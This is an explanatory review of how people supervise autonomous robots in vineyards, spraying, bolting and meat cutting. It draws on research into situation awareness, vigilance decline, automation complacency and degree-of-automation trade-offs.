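# Human monitoring of robot task progress in safety-critical industrial and agricultural processes

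## What does it mean to monitor a robot's task progress?

Monitoring a robot's task progress means knowing which parts of a job the robot has finished, which part it is doing now and which parts remain. The person monitoring is typically a farm worker or plant technician. They do not steer the robot, may be some distance away from it and may have other robots to look after. Researchers treat the subject as part of human-robot interaction and borrow much of its vocabulary from earlier work on pilots and others who watch over automated systems.

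For a long time, people in industry rarely had to ask what monitoring a robot's progress meant, because a robot in a fenced cell repeated the same movements all day and anyone who knew the cycle knew what came next. Robots now also work in vineyards, on pipe joints and at cutting tables, where the next step depends on what the robot has just detected.

### Tasks and activities

An atomic task is a piece of work that the robot's plan treats as a single step, such as driving to the next vine, cutting a bunch, or tightening a bolt. An activity is a high-level job made up of several atomic tasks, such as harvesting a whole vineyard row. Some papers call an activity a process.

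Where one task ends and the next begins depends on the level of detail. A farmer counts cutting a bunch of grapes as one step, while the software that moves the arm handles it as several (reach, grip, cut, lower). *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili and colleagues, 2025) allows for this with a design in which a single step in the plan can stand for a longer activity. Anyone reporting progress therefore has to choose a level of detail, and a report of individual arm movements would tell a farmer very little.

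On a traditional production line, engineers fix both the tasks and their order, so "step four of nine" is a complete progress report because it implies that three steps are finished and five are still to come. Argenziano and colleagues describe fields and many plants as settings where the range of possible tasks is limited and known in advance, but the sequence changes with local conditions, outside events or new goals. For example, UK-RAS Network's *Agricultural Robotics* (2018) lists uneven, muddy ground and changing weather among the conditions a field robot must handle. "Step four" means little in these settings. A person or software has to record what the robot actually did, and the remaining tasks depend partly on conditions that nobody has observed yet.

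### A harvesting robot in a vineyard

A table-grape vineyard is a good running example. CANOPIES, an EU-funded research project with ten partners and a budget of about €6.9 million, ran from 2021 to 2024 and aimed to have teams of robots work alongside farm workers. *Robots as new farm hands*, the EU's description of the project on CORDIS, says the robots' two jobs were harvesting and pruning, and that some robots had arms while others carried loads. It also lists the difficulties: light and shadow change through the day, branches get in the way, and people stand within reach of the machines.

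Argenziano and colleagues formalize the grape harvest as a scenario with two robots. The harvesting robot moves along a row and classifies each bunch as ripe, unripe or, when an error occurs, unknown. Whether it harvests the bunch depends on that result. When its box is full, it calls the support robot, which takes the grapes to the warehouse.

The planning model contains only four locations, thirteen conditions and six actions. But ten bunches, each with three possible results, can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different patterns of findings, not counting the points at which the box might fill up. Nobody can therefore write out the right sequence in advance and check it off as the robot works.

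Suppose the robot is halfway down a row of vines. It has cut thirty bunches, left four unripe ones hanging and passed one whose ripeness it could not determine. Its box is full, so it has called the support robot and stopped. Once the box is empty, it will go on to the next vine, where it may or may not cut anything. All of this is the robot's task progress, and a fair amount of it is invisible from the end of the row. The undetermined bunch is easy to lose track of because the robot has passed it without establishing whether it should be cut. Argenziano and colleagues built a system around this scenario that uses a language model to answer a farmer's spoken or typed questions.

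### Who the supervisor is

A supervisor is a person who watches an autonomous machine and can stop, restart or redirect it without driving it. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) separates this role from that of the driver, who is responsible for the machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. Somebody who steers a tractor with a joystick from the farmhouse is therefore still driving it. A supervisor checks on the machine from time to time, through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts only the few orders the regulation allows. Roboticists use the word a little more widely, and would include telling the machine to do a different job.

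People can stand in other relations to a robot as well. Scholtz, in *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (2002), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes five roles:

- The supervisor monitors the system and passes any necessary intervention to the right person.
- The operator adjusts the robot's control settings, or takes over and drives it remotely.
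- The mechanic adjusts physical parts such as a camera.
- The teammate works with the robot and can give it commands that suit the moment, without changing the overall plan.
- The bystander gives no commands at all but shares the space, and so needs some idea of how the robot behaves.

In the vineyard, a worker picking grapes at the next vine is a teammate, and a visitor crossing the row is a bystander. The supervisor's job is to track the whole row's progress, though the picker may know one part of it best. Scholtz also notes that a supervisor may have to handle several robots at once.

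The same person can supervise a robot at one moment and operate it the next. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes supervisory control, an arrangement common in the maintenance of large scientific facilities. The robot carries out certain phases automatically, while a person decides when it moves from one phase to the next and can take control at any time. Anyone who takes control switches from supervising the robot to operating it, and has to know what state the work was in when they took over.

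### Situation awareness

A supervisor tries to maintain what is usually called situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. This three-level account comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and is still used. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), which compares augmented-reality and mobile interfaces for people working with robots, describes the levels as follows, with the vineyard example added here.

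Perception is noticing the relevant things and their condition, for example that the harvesting robot is standing still and its box is full. Comprehension is putting those facts together to understand that the robot is waiting for the support robot and has not broken down. Projection is working out what will follow, in this case that picking will not resume for some minutes because the support robot is busy at the far end of the vineyard.

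Awareness in this sense is selective. In Scholtz's example, most people driving home will not notice a newly repainted house, but they will certainly notice a car pulling out in front of it. In research on pilots that Scholtz cites, 76% of errors in situation awareness occurred at the lowest level, where the pilot failed to perceive necessary information. This can happen because the person misses the information or because the system never shows it.

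Researchers can also measure awareness directly. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they freeze a simulated task, blank the screen and ask about all three levels. For the vineyard, they might ask which bunches the robot skipped, why it has stopped and where it will be in ten minutes.

The three levels correspond only roughly to past, present and future, so the match is best used as a rough guide to what a supervisor needs to be told. Projection is about the future, and perception is mostly about the present. The past fits less neatly because it helps a supervisor both understand the present and predict the future. For example, a supervisor can tell that a motionless robot is waiting, and has not failed, only by knowing that it has just filled its box. Models of what a machine should report do not follow the tenses closely either. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency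 For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes one with three levels: the machine's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and the outcomes it projects. Plans are on the first level, although they concern the future.

Projection should also cover potential problems. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that a robot should show its operator its current and predicted state, including failures and declining performance. The paper gives the example of showing battery power relative to the distance left to travel, along with the uncertainty of the forecast. The harvesting robot would therefore warn its operator, well before the end of the row, that its charge may not last.

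Task progress is only one part of situation awareness. Scholtz sorts the information that the supervisor of a self-driving vehicle needs into four categories: fixed surroundings, changing surroundings, the state of the vehicle, and the task itself, which includes progress information such as the distance to the destination or to the next decision. A supervisor could know how much of a row remains without knowing that a worker has just walked into it. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* raises a similar worry that augmented reality might help people monitor the robot but leave their awareness of its surroundings unchanged.

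### What makes a process safety-critical

Here, a process is safety-critical if a robot can injure someone, damage equipment or release something harmful by doing a task badly, skipping it or doing it in the wrong order. The grape harvest is a mild case, with much more room for error than some other jobs. The main danger is a moving arm close to people, and an unripe bunch in the box only costs money.

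The EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to design pesticide sprayers so that the pesticide lands on the target area and does not drift elsewhere. The operator must be able to monitor the application easily and accurately, and to stop it immediately. This matters because nobody can recover the pesticide if a sprayer treats the same row twice or continues past the edge of the field.

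A bolting robot feeds in the bolt, aligns it, tightens it and finishes the joint, and Pagliara and colleagues stress that each step has to succeed before the next can. Typical faults are misaligned parts, overtightening, jamming and cross-threading, in which the two threads engage at the wrong angle. A bolt that went in crooked at the second step may look finished at the fourth, and they warn that an undetected fault in a nuclear plant can have severe consequences. They also cite a study of people bolting by hand, in which 67.6% of participants made mistakes while tightening a sequence of five bolts with a calibrated wrench. The mistakes included tightening in the wrong order and forgetting to change the torque setting, which are largely failures to keep track of progress.

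Meat cutting puts a powered knife next to human hands. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues, 2025) describes another hazard, bone inside the meat, which the robot's camera cannot detect. Bone can push the knife off its planned path, leave the cut unfinished or break the blade.

### Progress monitoring and protective stops

Monitoring a robot's task progress means checking whether the robot is doing the right job and how far it has got. This differs from most of what people call robot safety, which consists of protective functions that deal with immediate danger, such as emergency stops, sensors that detect a person nearby and limits on force.

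The meat-cutting robot built by Parekh and colleagues has separate mechanisms for monitoring safety and task progress. A camera above the table tracks 21 points on any hand in view, and the robot stops if any of them enters the zone around it. A force sensor on the knife mount triggers an emergency stop when resistance rises above what meat normally gives. Neither device detects whether the robot completed the cut. To check that, the robot photographs the meat before and after the cut and measures how far it has shifted. A clean cut should leave the meat more or less in place, whereas a knife that catches on bone tends to drag it along. The software converts the shift into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, and a set of lights warns the workers. Because this check measures movement rather than the cut itself, it might miss a cut that was too shallow.

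Protective functions should not have to wait for a person. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is sending it orders. But a machine can pass all of these safety checks and still be doing the wrong job. For example, a harvesting robot might be in the wrong row, picking fruit that needed another week on the vine. If nobody is near it and the forces on its arm are within limits, nothing will trigger its protective devices. Conversely, a robot that is doing the right job must still stop when someone steps in front of it.

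A protective stop can also leave a task half finished, with a bolt tightened to only part of its final torque or a knife halfway through a joint of meat. Before restarting the machine, the supervisor has to find out how far it got. If a sprayer stops in the middle of a row and then starts the row again, the first half will get a double dose.

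## Why must a person follow past, present and future actions?

Before restarting a robot, a supervisor needs to know how far it got, why it stopped and what it will do when somebody presses resume. Argenziano and colleagues argue that people need to follow a robot's past, present and future actions to make sure the work is correct and to make decisions in time. Following each of these helps with a different kind of mistake.

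### The past: skipped work, doubled work and handovers

A record of past work mainly guards against leaving something out or doing it twice. If the harvesting robot's software marks a row as done when the robot reaches the far end, it will do so even if the gripper jammed two-thirds of the way along. The last third of the crop is then still on the vines, and nobody will send a robot back for it. With a sprayer, a gap in the record can cause the opposite mistake, because a supervisor who is unsure whether a row was sprayed may spray it again.

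The record matters most to a person taking over. Someone who arrives at noon and finds the harvesting robot idle with a half-full box has seen none of the morning's work. They need to know which bunches the robot left hanging and why, because an unripe bunch needs another visit next week, while one the robot failed to classify needs somebody to look at it today.

Knowing past actions also helps people predict what is coming. *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (Ju, Mandel and colleagues, 2021) describes a tractor operator who called out "ROCK" and reached for the controls of the cultivator, a tool that works the soil between crop rows. The researchers could see no rock. The operator had seen an uncultivated patch, which meant that others had lifted the cultivator there before, usually because of a rock. Repairs were so expensive that he preferred to assume the rock was still there.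 A log that listed the row only as "cultivated" would not have shown the patch.

### The present: stalls and wrong targets

A stalled harvesting robot needs someone's help only if it has broken down, not if it is just waiting for the support robot. A moving robot can be harder to judge. It might be cutting steadily but taking unripe bunches because the afternoon light has changed how the fruit looks on camera. To notice this, the supervisor has to compare the robot's classification of each bunch with the fruit itself. If the robot cuts a bunch every ten seconds, the farm loses sixty bunches in a ten-minute delay.

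Knowing the present state also helps a supervisor choose how to respond. Unmanned Systems Technology (2020), a trade magazine, describes GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer. If the pump pressure or flow drops, the vehicle's icon flashes red on the supervisor's map. The supervisor can stop the machine immediately or let it continue to the end of the row, where it is easier to reach. The better choice depends on how much of the row is left and how badly the machine is spraying.

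### The future: the only chance to prevent an error

Knowing a robot's past actions helps people repair a mistake, and knowing its present actions helps them limit it, but to prevent a mistake they must know what the robot will do next. Prevention matters in harvesting because picked grapes cannot be put back on the vine. Suppose a harvesting robot has finished row six correctly and will next pick row seven, which a worker sprayed yesterday. The grapes there are ripe, but the minimum waiting time between spraying and picking has not passed. The robot's log and current status look normal, so a person can see the problem only in its plan.

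A supervisor can prevent only some errors this way. The vineyard robot follows a policy, a plan that specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. It can therefore report in advance that it will cut ripe bunches, leave unripe ones and call the support robot when its box is full, but not how many bunches it will cut in row seven. From this report, a supervisor can catch a wrong row or a wrong rule but cannot foresee that the robot will misjudge a particular bunch in twenty minutes.

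People also need to know the plan to organize their own work. A GUSS operator can program each sprayer to cover, say, four rows per refill. The sprayer then stops as it turns into the fifth row, where the driver of the refill truck can be waiting. If communications fail, the sprayer continues to its next programmed refill point and stops. Until then, the supervisor has no current information about the sprayer but knows where it will stop.

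People rarely separate past, present and future actions this neatly. When Argenziano and colleagues tried their question-answering system with seven expert farmers in a simulator, its answers about the present often also mentioned the previous or next step.

### How one unnoticed error spreads

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. An autonomous sprayer is treating a large field with herbicide. Its boom, a 24-metre-wide arm, carries 48 nozzles half a metre apart. The sprayer travels at 12 km/h, or 200 metres a minute.

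At 9:00, grit blocks one of the sprayer's 48 nozzles. The controller measures only the total flow and keeps it constant, so the other 47 each deliver about 2% more. The flow reading stays on target and the tank empties on schedule, but a strip half a metre wide behind the boom gets too little herbicide. For simplicity, this example assumes it gets none.

If the supervisor notices at 9:05, the strip is one kilometre long and covers 0.05 hectares. Someone can clean the nozzle and treat the strip again. If nobody notices for two hours of continuous spraying, the sprayer will have covered 57.6 hectares and missed 1.2 of them, in strips totalling 24 kilometres.

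At 11:00 a different supervisor takes over. The map shows the whole area as treated, so they send the sprayer to the next field with the nozzle still blocked. Three weeks later, weeds come up in the strips. Because the record shows a full dose everywhere, the farmer might reasonably conclude that the weeds are resistant to the herbicide and buy a different one. Respraying the whole area with the original product would be wasteful too, because 56.4 hectares would get a second dose just to treat the 1.2 that missed the first.

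With a display of each nozzle's status, the supervisor could have caught the blockage at 9:05. Three weeks later, a log of the flow through each nozzle would have shown where the strips were and made resistance a less likely explanation. The plan would have shown the 11:00 supervisor that a new field was coming up, which is a good time to check the boom, though it could not have revealed the blockage itself.

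Something similar happens with real sprayers when they turn, because the outer end of the boom moves faster than the rest. According to Precision Planting's *Winter Conference 2026 The Power of Precision Spraying*, traditional controllers often apply 30–40% too little there, and weeds can grow up to three times as densely as in the straight sections. Precision Planting has a commercial interest in these figures, but the difference in speed is not in doubt. Errors like this can also persist because people do not see them happen. In an article by Zemlicka for the trade magazine *Precision Farming Dealer*, an interviewee named Shearer says that farmers tolerate some spraying errors because they can't see them, but do not accept errors in seeding or harvesting, where the results are obvious.

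### What sprayer operators look at

People who drive sprayers already follow past, present and future actions, mostly by looking around. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, used a camera in the cab to observe one operator's head and eye movements. They identified nine "look zones", the areas that took up his visual attention, and found that he spent 39% of his time looking at the zone ahead of the sprayer.

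The 39% figure comes from one driver, and drivers have reasons to look ahead that remote supervisors do not share, so it should not determine how much of a supervisor's screen shows the view ahead. Edet and Mann therefore also showed ten video clips of a working sprayer to 29 operators, all of whom had at least two years' experience with sprayers (Mann, Edet and colleagues, 2021, *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*). The operators described what they learned from each clip and rated its importance on a five-point scale. The table shows four of the views, with the share of operators who mentioned each piece of information and the share who gave the view one of the top two ratings.

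| View | What operators learned from it | Rated important |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead, from the cab | Too windy to spray (48%), staying on track (28%), turning at the end of the field (28%) | 79% |
| Right side of the boom | No blocked nozzles (38%), boom height (28%) | 83% |
| From a drone | Distance from boom to field edge (31%), sprayer's location (28%), field condition (28%) | 31% |
| Field behind the sprayer | Spray drift (31%), wheels in line with old tracks (28%) | 31% |

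The two highest-rated views show what is ahead of the sprayer and what it is doing now. Operators rated views of past work lower, possibly because drivers are used to working without a good view of it. Only 3% of the operators said they typically had the drone's view, but 82% of the others thought it would be useful, and one use operators mentioned was seeing how much work the sprayer had done. Edet and Mann therefore provide some evidence that a remote supervisor could know more about past work than a driver in the cab. The ratings also depend on how the researchers framed each shot, since operators tended to describe whatever was most prominent in it.

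### What farmers want to know

To study farmers' expectations, Edet, Hawley and Mann sent a questionnaire to farmers and to agriculture students at universities in western Canada (*Remote supervision of autonomous agricultural sprayers*, 2018). They then asked experienced operators to rank each piece of information the respondents had recommended. Their conference paper *Automation of Agricultural Machines* (2018), apparently based on the same survey, reports 141 responses, 61 of them usable. Just over half of these respondents had five years' experience or less.

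In the conference paper, 69% of respondents said they would accept an autonomous sprayer. Of those who would not, 42% wanted to keep full control of the steering. The rest had other worries, including blocked nozzles, drifting spray, the spray pattern, breakdowns and no longer being able to see the crop while spraying. A driver now checks several of these things by looking out of the window.

Mann and colleagues report that at least 75% of the respondents wanted a remote supervisor's display to show the past (the area covered and the route taken) and the present (the current location, nozzle status and application rate). At least 75% also wanted warnings of blocked nozzles, obstacles and breakdowns.

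Two survey results fit less well with the case for following past, present and future actions. Between 51% and 75% of respondents wanted the display to show skipped or doubled application, but only 25–50% wanted a warning about it. People who can see the area covered may expect to spot the gaps themselves, or Shearer may be right that farmers tolerate what they cannot see. The planned route appears only among the respondents' own suggestions, with no percentage, so the questionnaire probably did not offer it as an option. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how much farmers want to know about the future.

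Edet (2021) later built a display based on this work, described in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*. Mann and colleagues reproduce Edet's seven requirements for such a display, one of which is that the supervisor can query the machine about its planned actions.

### What the operator loses by leaving the cab

Ju and colleagues instead wanted to find out how people work with the automation that farms already have. They fitted a tractor with FarmWoZ, a system of three cameras, a location sensor and a computer voice that read out the researchers' typed questions. In 2019 they recorded ten cultivating sessions on a farm in upstate New York, mainly with one operator. The tractor steered itself along each row, and the cultivator used cameras to stay between the plants.

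The operator still had to monitor the automated systems constantly and make small corrections, and he turned forward and back so often that it looked physically demanding. He also had to turn the tractor around at the end of each row and lift the cultivator over rocks. Later in the season, the plants were bigger and easier for the cultivator's cameras to detect, and the operator had learned where he could trust the system, so he had time to look at his phone between checks.

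The researchers concluded that they needed all three cameras. The front camera showed what was coming, the rear camera showed the work itself, and the cab camera showed how the operator responded. But they still missed some of the most useful moments. The cultivator broke a tine shortly after one session ended, and they never managed to observe night work, when the operator found it harder to see whether the machines were working properly. The study covered one farm and one main operator, so it cannot show how much checking is typical, but it shows how much a largely self-driving machine can still need.

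Mann and colleagues note that operators can often detect existing or impending problems from changes in a machine's sound, so hearing gives them information about the future as well as the present. A remote supervisor hears the machine only if a microphone picks it up, and then less clearly. They also cannot feel vibration through the seat or smell an overheating belt, and they see only where the cameras point. A supervisor at the edge of the field can at least walk over and look. In a separate study, Edet and Mann (2020) interviewed designers of autonomous farm machines, and supervision from close to the field came out as the most workable of four options, ahead of the farm office and places outside the farm.

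### Is it enough for the machine to stop and ask?

A reasonable objection is that a well-designed machine should detect its own problems, stop and call for help, so nobody has to follow its steps. Mann and colleagues describe a system of orchard tractors, presented in 2012, that works this way. The tractors carry cameras, but nobody has to watch the video continuously. When a tractor detects an obstacle, it stops and sends a warning. The supervisor then looks at the video and either sends a worker to clear the way or tells the tractor the warning was a false alarm.

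Cost is a strong argument for this approach. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, point out that autonomous farming can be cheaper than conventional farming, but often becomes more expensive if the law requires constant supervision on site. They add that closer supervision can still be worth the cost when the robots or the work need frequent intervention.

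The objection is a convincing argument against constant watching, but a supervisor who answers a robot's call for help still needs to know what it has done and what it will do next before restarting it. More importantly, a robot can only report problems that it detects, and some errors affect the information it would use to check itself. A robot that classifies unripe grapes as ripe will record a successful harvest. If a sprayer's estimate of its position is two metres off, its coverage map will be off by the same amount and will still look complete. A sprayer with the wrong chemical in its tank may run without a fault from the first row to the last.

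Better sensors can help the machine detect some of these errors. A controller that measures only total flow can't detect a blocked nozzle, but a sensor on every nozzle easily can. Software that checks the work independently might catch other errors. But each sensor or check covers only the faults that somebody anticipated, so relying on the machine to stop and request human input makes most sense where the likely faults are well known and mistakes are easy to correct.

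For spraying and harvesting, a sensible compromise is to let the machine work unwatched most of the time and have a person check it when a mistake would be hard to undo. Before the sprayer enters a new field, for instance, the supervisor would check the planned route, the contents of the tank and the record of the last field. Some of these checks should not depend on the robot's own data, so the supervisor may need to walk a few rows or taste the grapes.

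## How well can a person watch a machine that usually works?

People can watch a machine well for a short time, and probably for longer if they are also helping to run it. They do much worse when they watch for hours and almost nothing goes wrong, as happens when they supervise a reliable autonomous robot. Checking a sprayer before it enters each new field, for example, only helps if the supervisor is still paying attention at the tenth field.

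Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and students in simulators. They have found that attention declines during a watch, that people who only watch a process understand it less well, and that steady reliability makes them check less. Some have long argued that watching also erodes the skills people need to take over.

### Attention declines during a watch

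Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of how it declines over time. In one well-known test, people watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in steps, and had to report the occasional double step. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening for signals.

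The review also reproduces results from three laboratories, where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In two of them, people caught about 70% of the signals at first and just over half by the end of watches lasting 80 and 120 minutes. In the third, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. These signals were far more frequent than serious faults in a harvesting robot, which might have one in a week.

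Psychologists disagree about why observers miss more signals over time. Observers might lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from the background, or they might become more cautious and want stronger evidence before they report anything. It is hard to tell which, because most observers give very few false alarms. Suppose someone catches 80% of signals at the start and 60% an hour later, with false alarms at about 1% throughout. A loss of sensitivity would explain these figures, but greater caution could produce nearly the same ones. Although greater caution should also reduce false alarms, a rate of 1% has almost no room to fall.

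Observers might become more cautious because they begin by expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. The review cites Craig, who analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea. A supervisor who has seen no wrongly picked grapes for a month has good reason to expect none today. Observers may also stop looking, and the results in *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) support models in which mind wandering causes part of the decline.

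The kind of help a supervisor needs depends on which explanation applies. An alert can regain the attention of a supervisor who has looked away, but it will help less if the supervisor saw an odd-looking bunch of grapes and decided it was probably fine.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch an automated process instead of running it can lose skill and lose track of what the machine is doing, even when they are wide awake. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision, did some or all of the work and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept before it.

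Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who chooses a route has to compare the options, which helps them understand the situation. Someone who watches a computer choose can read the same information without putting it together. In the vineyard, a picker who leaves a bunch hanging has looked at its colour and perhaps thought about when to come back, whereas a supervisor who sees the word "unripe" on a screen has done neither.

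Workload in the experiment did not differ significantly between the levels of automation, so it is less likely that people lost awareness simply because they had too little to do. This suggests that what people are doing affects their awareness more than how busy they are.

### Why steady reliability makes people check less

It makes sense to check a reliable machine less often. The tractor operator in upstate New York did this once he learned where he could trust his cultivator. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has been reliable so far.

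In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor a machine that usually works. They ran two experiments with 40 people, who each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simulated flight. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the method in more detail for a group of 24 adults.

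These participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer detected and corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

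From the second block on, people whose automation varied were significantly better at catching the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automated monitoring was switched off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

Whether constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. People watching a computer that always missed seven faults per block did about as badly as people watching one that always missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, based on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and that repetition strengthens this view. If the device's performance keeps changing, people have a reason to keep revising their view.

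Complacency also depended on having other work to do. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not (Parasuraman and colleagues). The sessions lasted only half an hour and the computer missed several faults in that time, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the research on vigilance. The finding suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. A farm supervisor nearly always has other work, because few farms could afford to pay someone just to watch.

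The "high" reliability in these experiments was also far below what a farmer would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is 99–100% reliable, but did not test this.

### The hardest part of the job, with the least practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. The paper is a short argument about process plants, with examples from aircraft, and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the rest. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which needs more skill than usual because the process is probably behaving strangely.

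Operators who mostly monitor get less practice at controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. After years of monitoring, an expert may control the plant as a beginner would. If the process then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy control caused it.

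Taking over also requires up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor responding to an alert from a stopped robot usually wants to restart it in much less time.

Watching for faults is a strange task to give a person. Companies often install a computer because it can make decisions faster and more accurately than people, so a person can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the sprayer's controller did with the blocked nozzle, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

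Bainbridge also feared that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the skills of the first, who had usually run the plants by hand. Agriculture may be at a similar stage. The people who watched sprayer videos for Mann and colleagues were all experienced operators. Someone who has only supervised sprayers from a screen might not recognise the same signs of trouble.

How much of this applies to a robot depends on whether it can simply stop. Bainbridge accepts automatic shutdown as the straightforward answer when it is simple and cheap, and finds the greatest difficulty in processes that someone must keep stable, such as flying an aircraft. A harvesting robot can wait in the row while its supervisor works out what happened. A bolting robot that stops with a joint half tightened may also be able to wait, but its supervisor still needs the skill to finish the job or undo it safely.

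### Does more automation make failures worse?

If watching erodes awareness and skill, people should cope worse with a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means degree of automation.

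The meta-analysis divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A harvesting robot automates all four if it photographs a bunch, classifies it, decides to cut it and cuts it. A system had a higher degree of automation if it automated later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which show how consistently one measure rises or falls with another. A value of +1 means every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means every increase went with a lower one.

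| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. More automation therefore tended to help while it worked, but to leave people less aware and less able to cope when it broke down. The figures do not show how much worse people performed, because the researchers ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly, not by how much. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts.

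The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only informs people with automation that also selects an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six experiments appear to have tested people after a breakdown, so the second figure is weak evidence. If it is right, it is a concern for people monitoring the robots discussed here, because these robots routinely choose their own actions.

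Results also differ between individual experiments. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Their experiment is one of two in the meta-analysis in which awareness tended to rise with automation. Overall, no intermediate level in the meta-analysis gave the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

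Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) directly challenged the idea that more automation reduces operators' situation awareness and makes them worse at dealing with failures. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator, using realistic procedures. Their situation awareness increased with automation, and they dealt with failures no worse.

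Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the automated system that guided operators through the procedures kept working. The measure of awareness covered which readings were important, but not their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

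The objection about the valve is the most important one for robot supervisors, who face both kinds of failure. If a sprayer's pump fails and its software reports this correctly, more automation may well help. But if the software classifies unripe grapes as ripe, the supervisor loses its help when they need it, and the nuclear study provides little reassurance about that case. Johnson (2025), writing about industrial systems, describes the trade-offs as clear. That seems too confident for experienced workers, since the evidence comes mostly from students and the main study of professionals suggests the opposite.

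### Do these results hold for people supervising robots?

One of the strongest results in the meta-analysis seems to come from an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. As automation increased, routine performance improved but awareness declined. The task is closer to robot supervision than flying a flight simulator is, though it was also simulated.

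Recent evidence about robots is more limited. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studies where people look when they watch two robots at once. Its tool records a person's gaze, replays moments when they looked from one camera view to another and asks them why. A language model then groups the answers into patterns, which the person can correct. The researchers hope that designers will eventually use these patterns to adapt robots and screens to each supervisor.

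Twelve people with no relevant experience each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots, each working in a kitchen, living room or hallway and shown from three camera views. To find out which activities drew people's gaze from one robot to the other, the researchers divided each activity's share of these gaze shifts by its share of the time. For example, if gripping took up 10% of the time but attracted 20% of the shifts, it would score 2.

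Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. A supervisor of harvesting robots who watched this way might pay the least attention to the robot that needs it most, because a robot that has silently broken down looks idle. One participant described being bored when a robot got stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to discover a new object. When participants looked back at their recordings, they also noticed habits such as losing interest when a scene became predictable.

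These remarks fit the older research, but Zhou and colleagues did not test vigilance or complacency. Eight minutes is much shorter than Mackworth's half hour, and the researchers did not measure whether people caught faults. They also asked participants to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where the participants looked.

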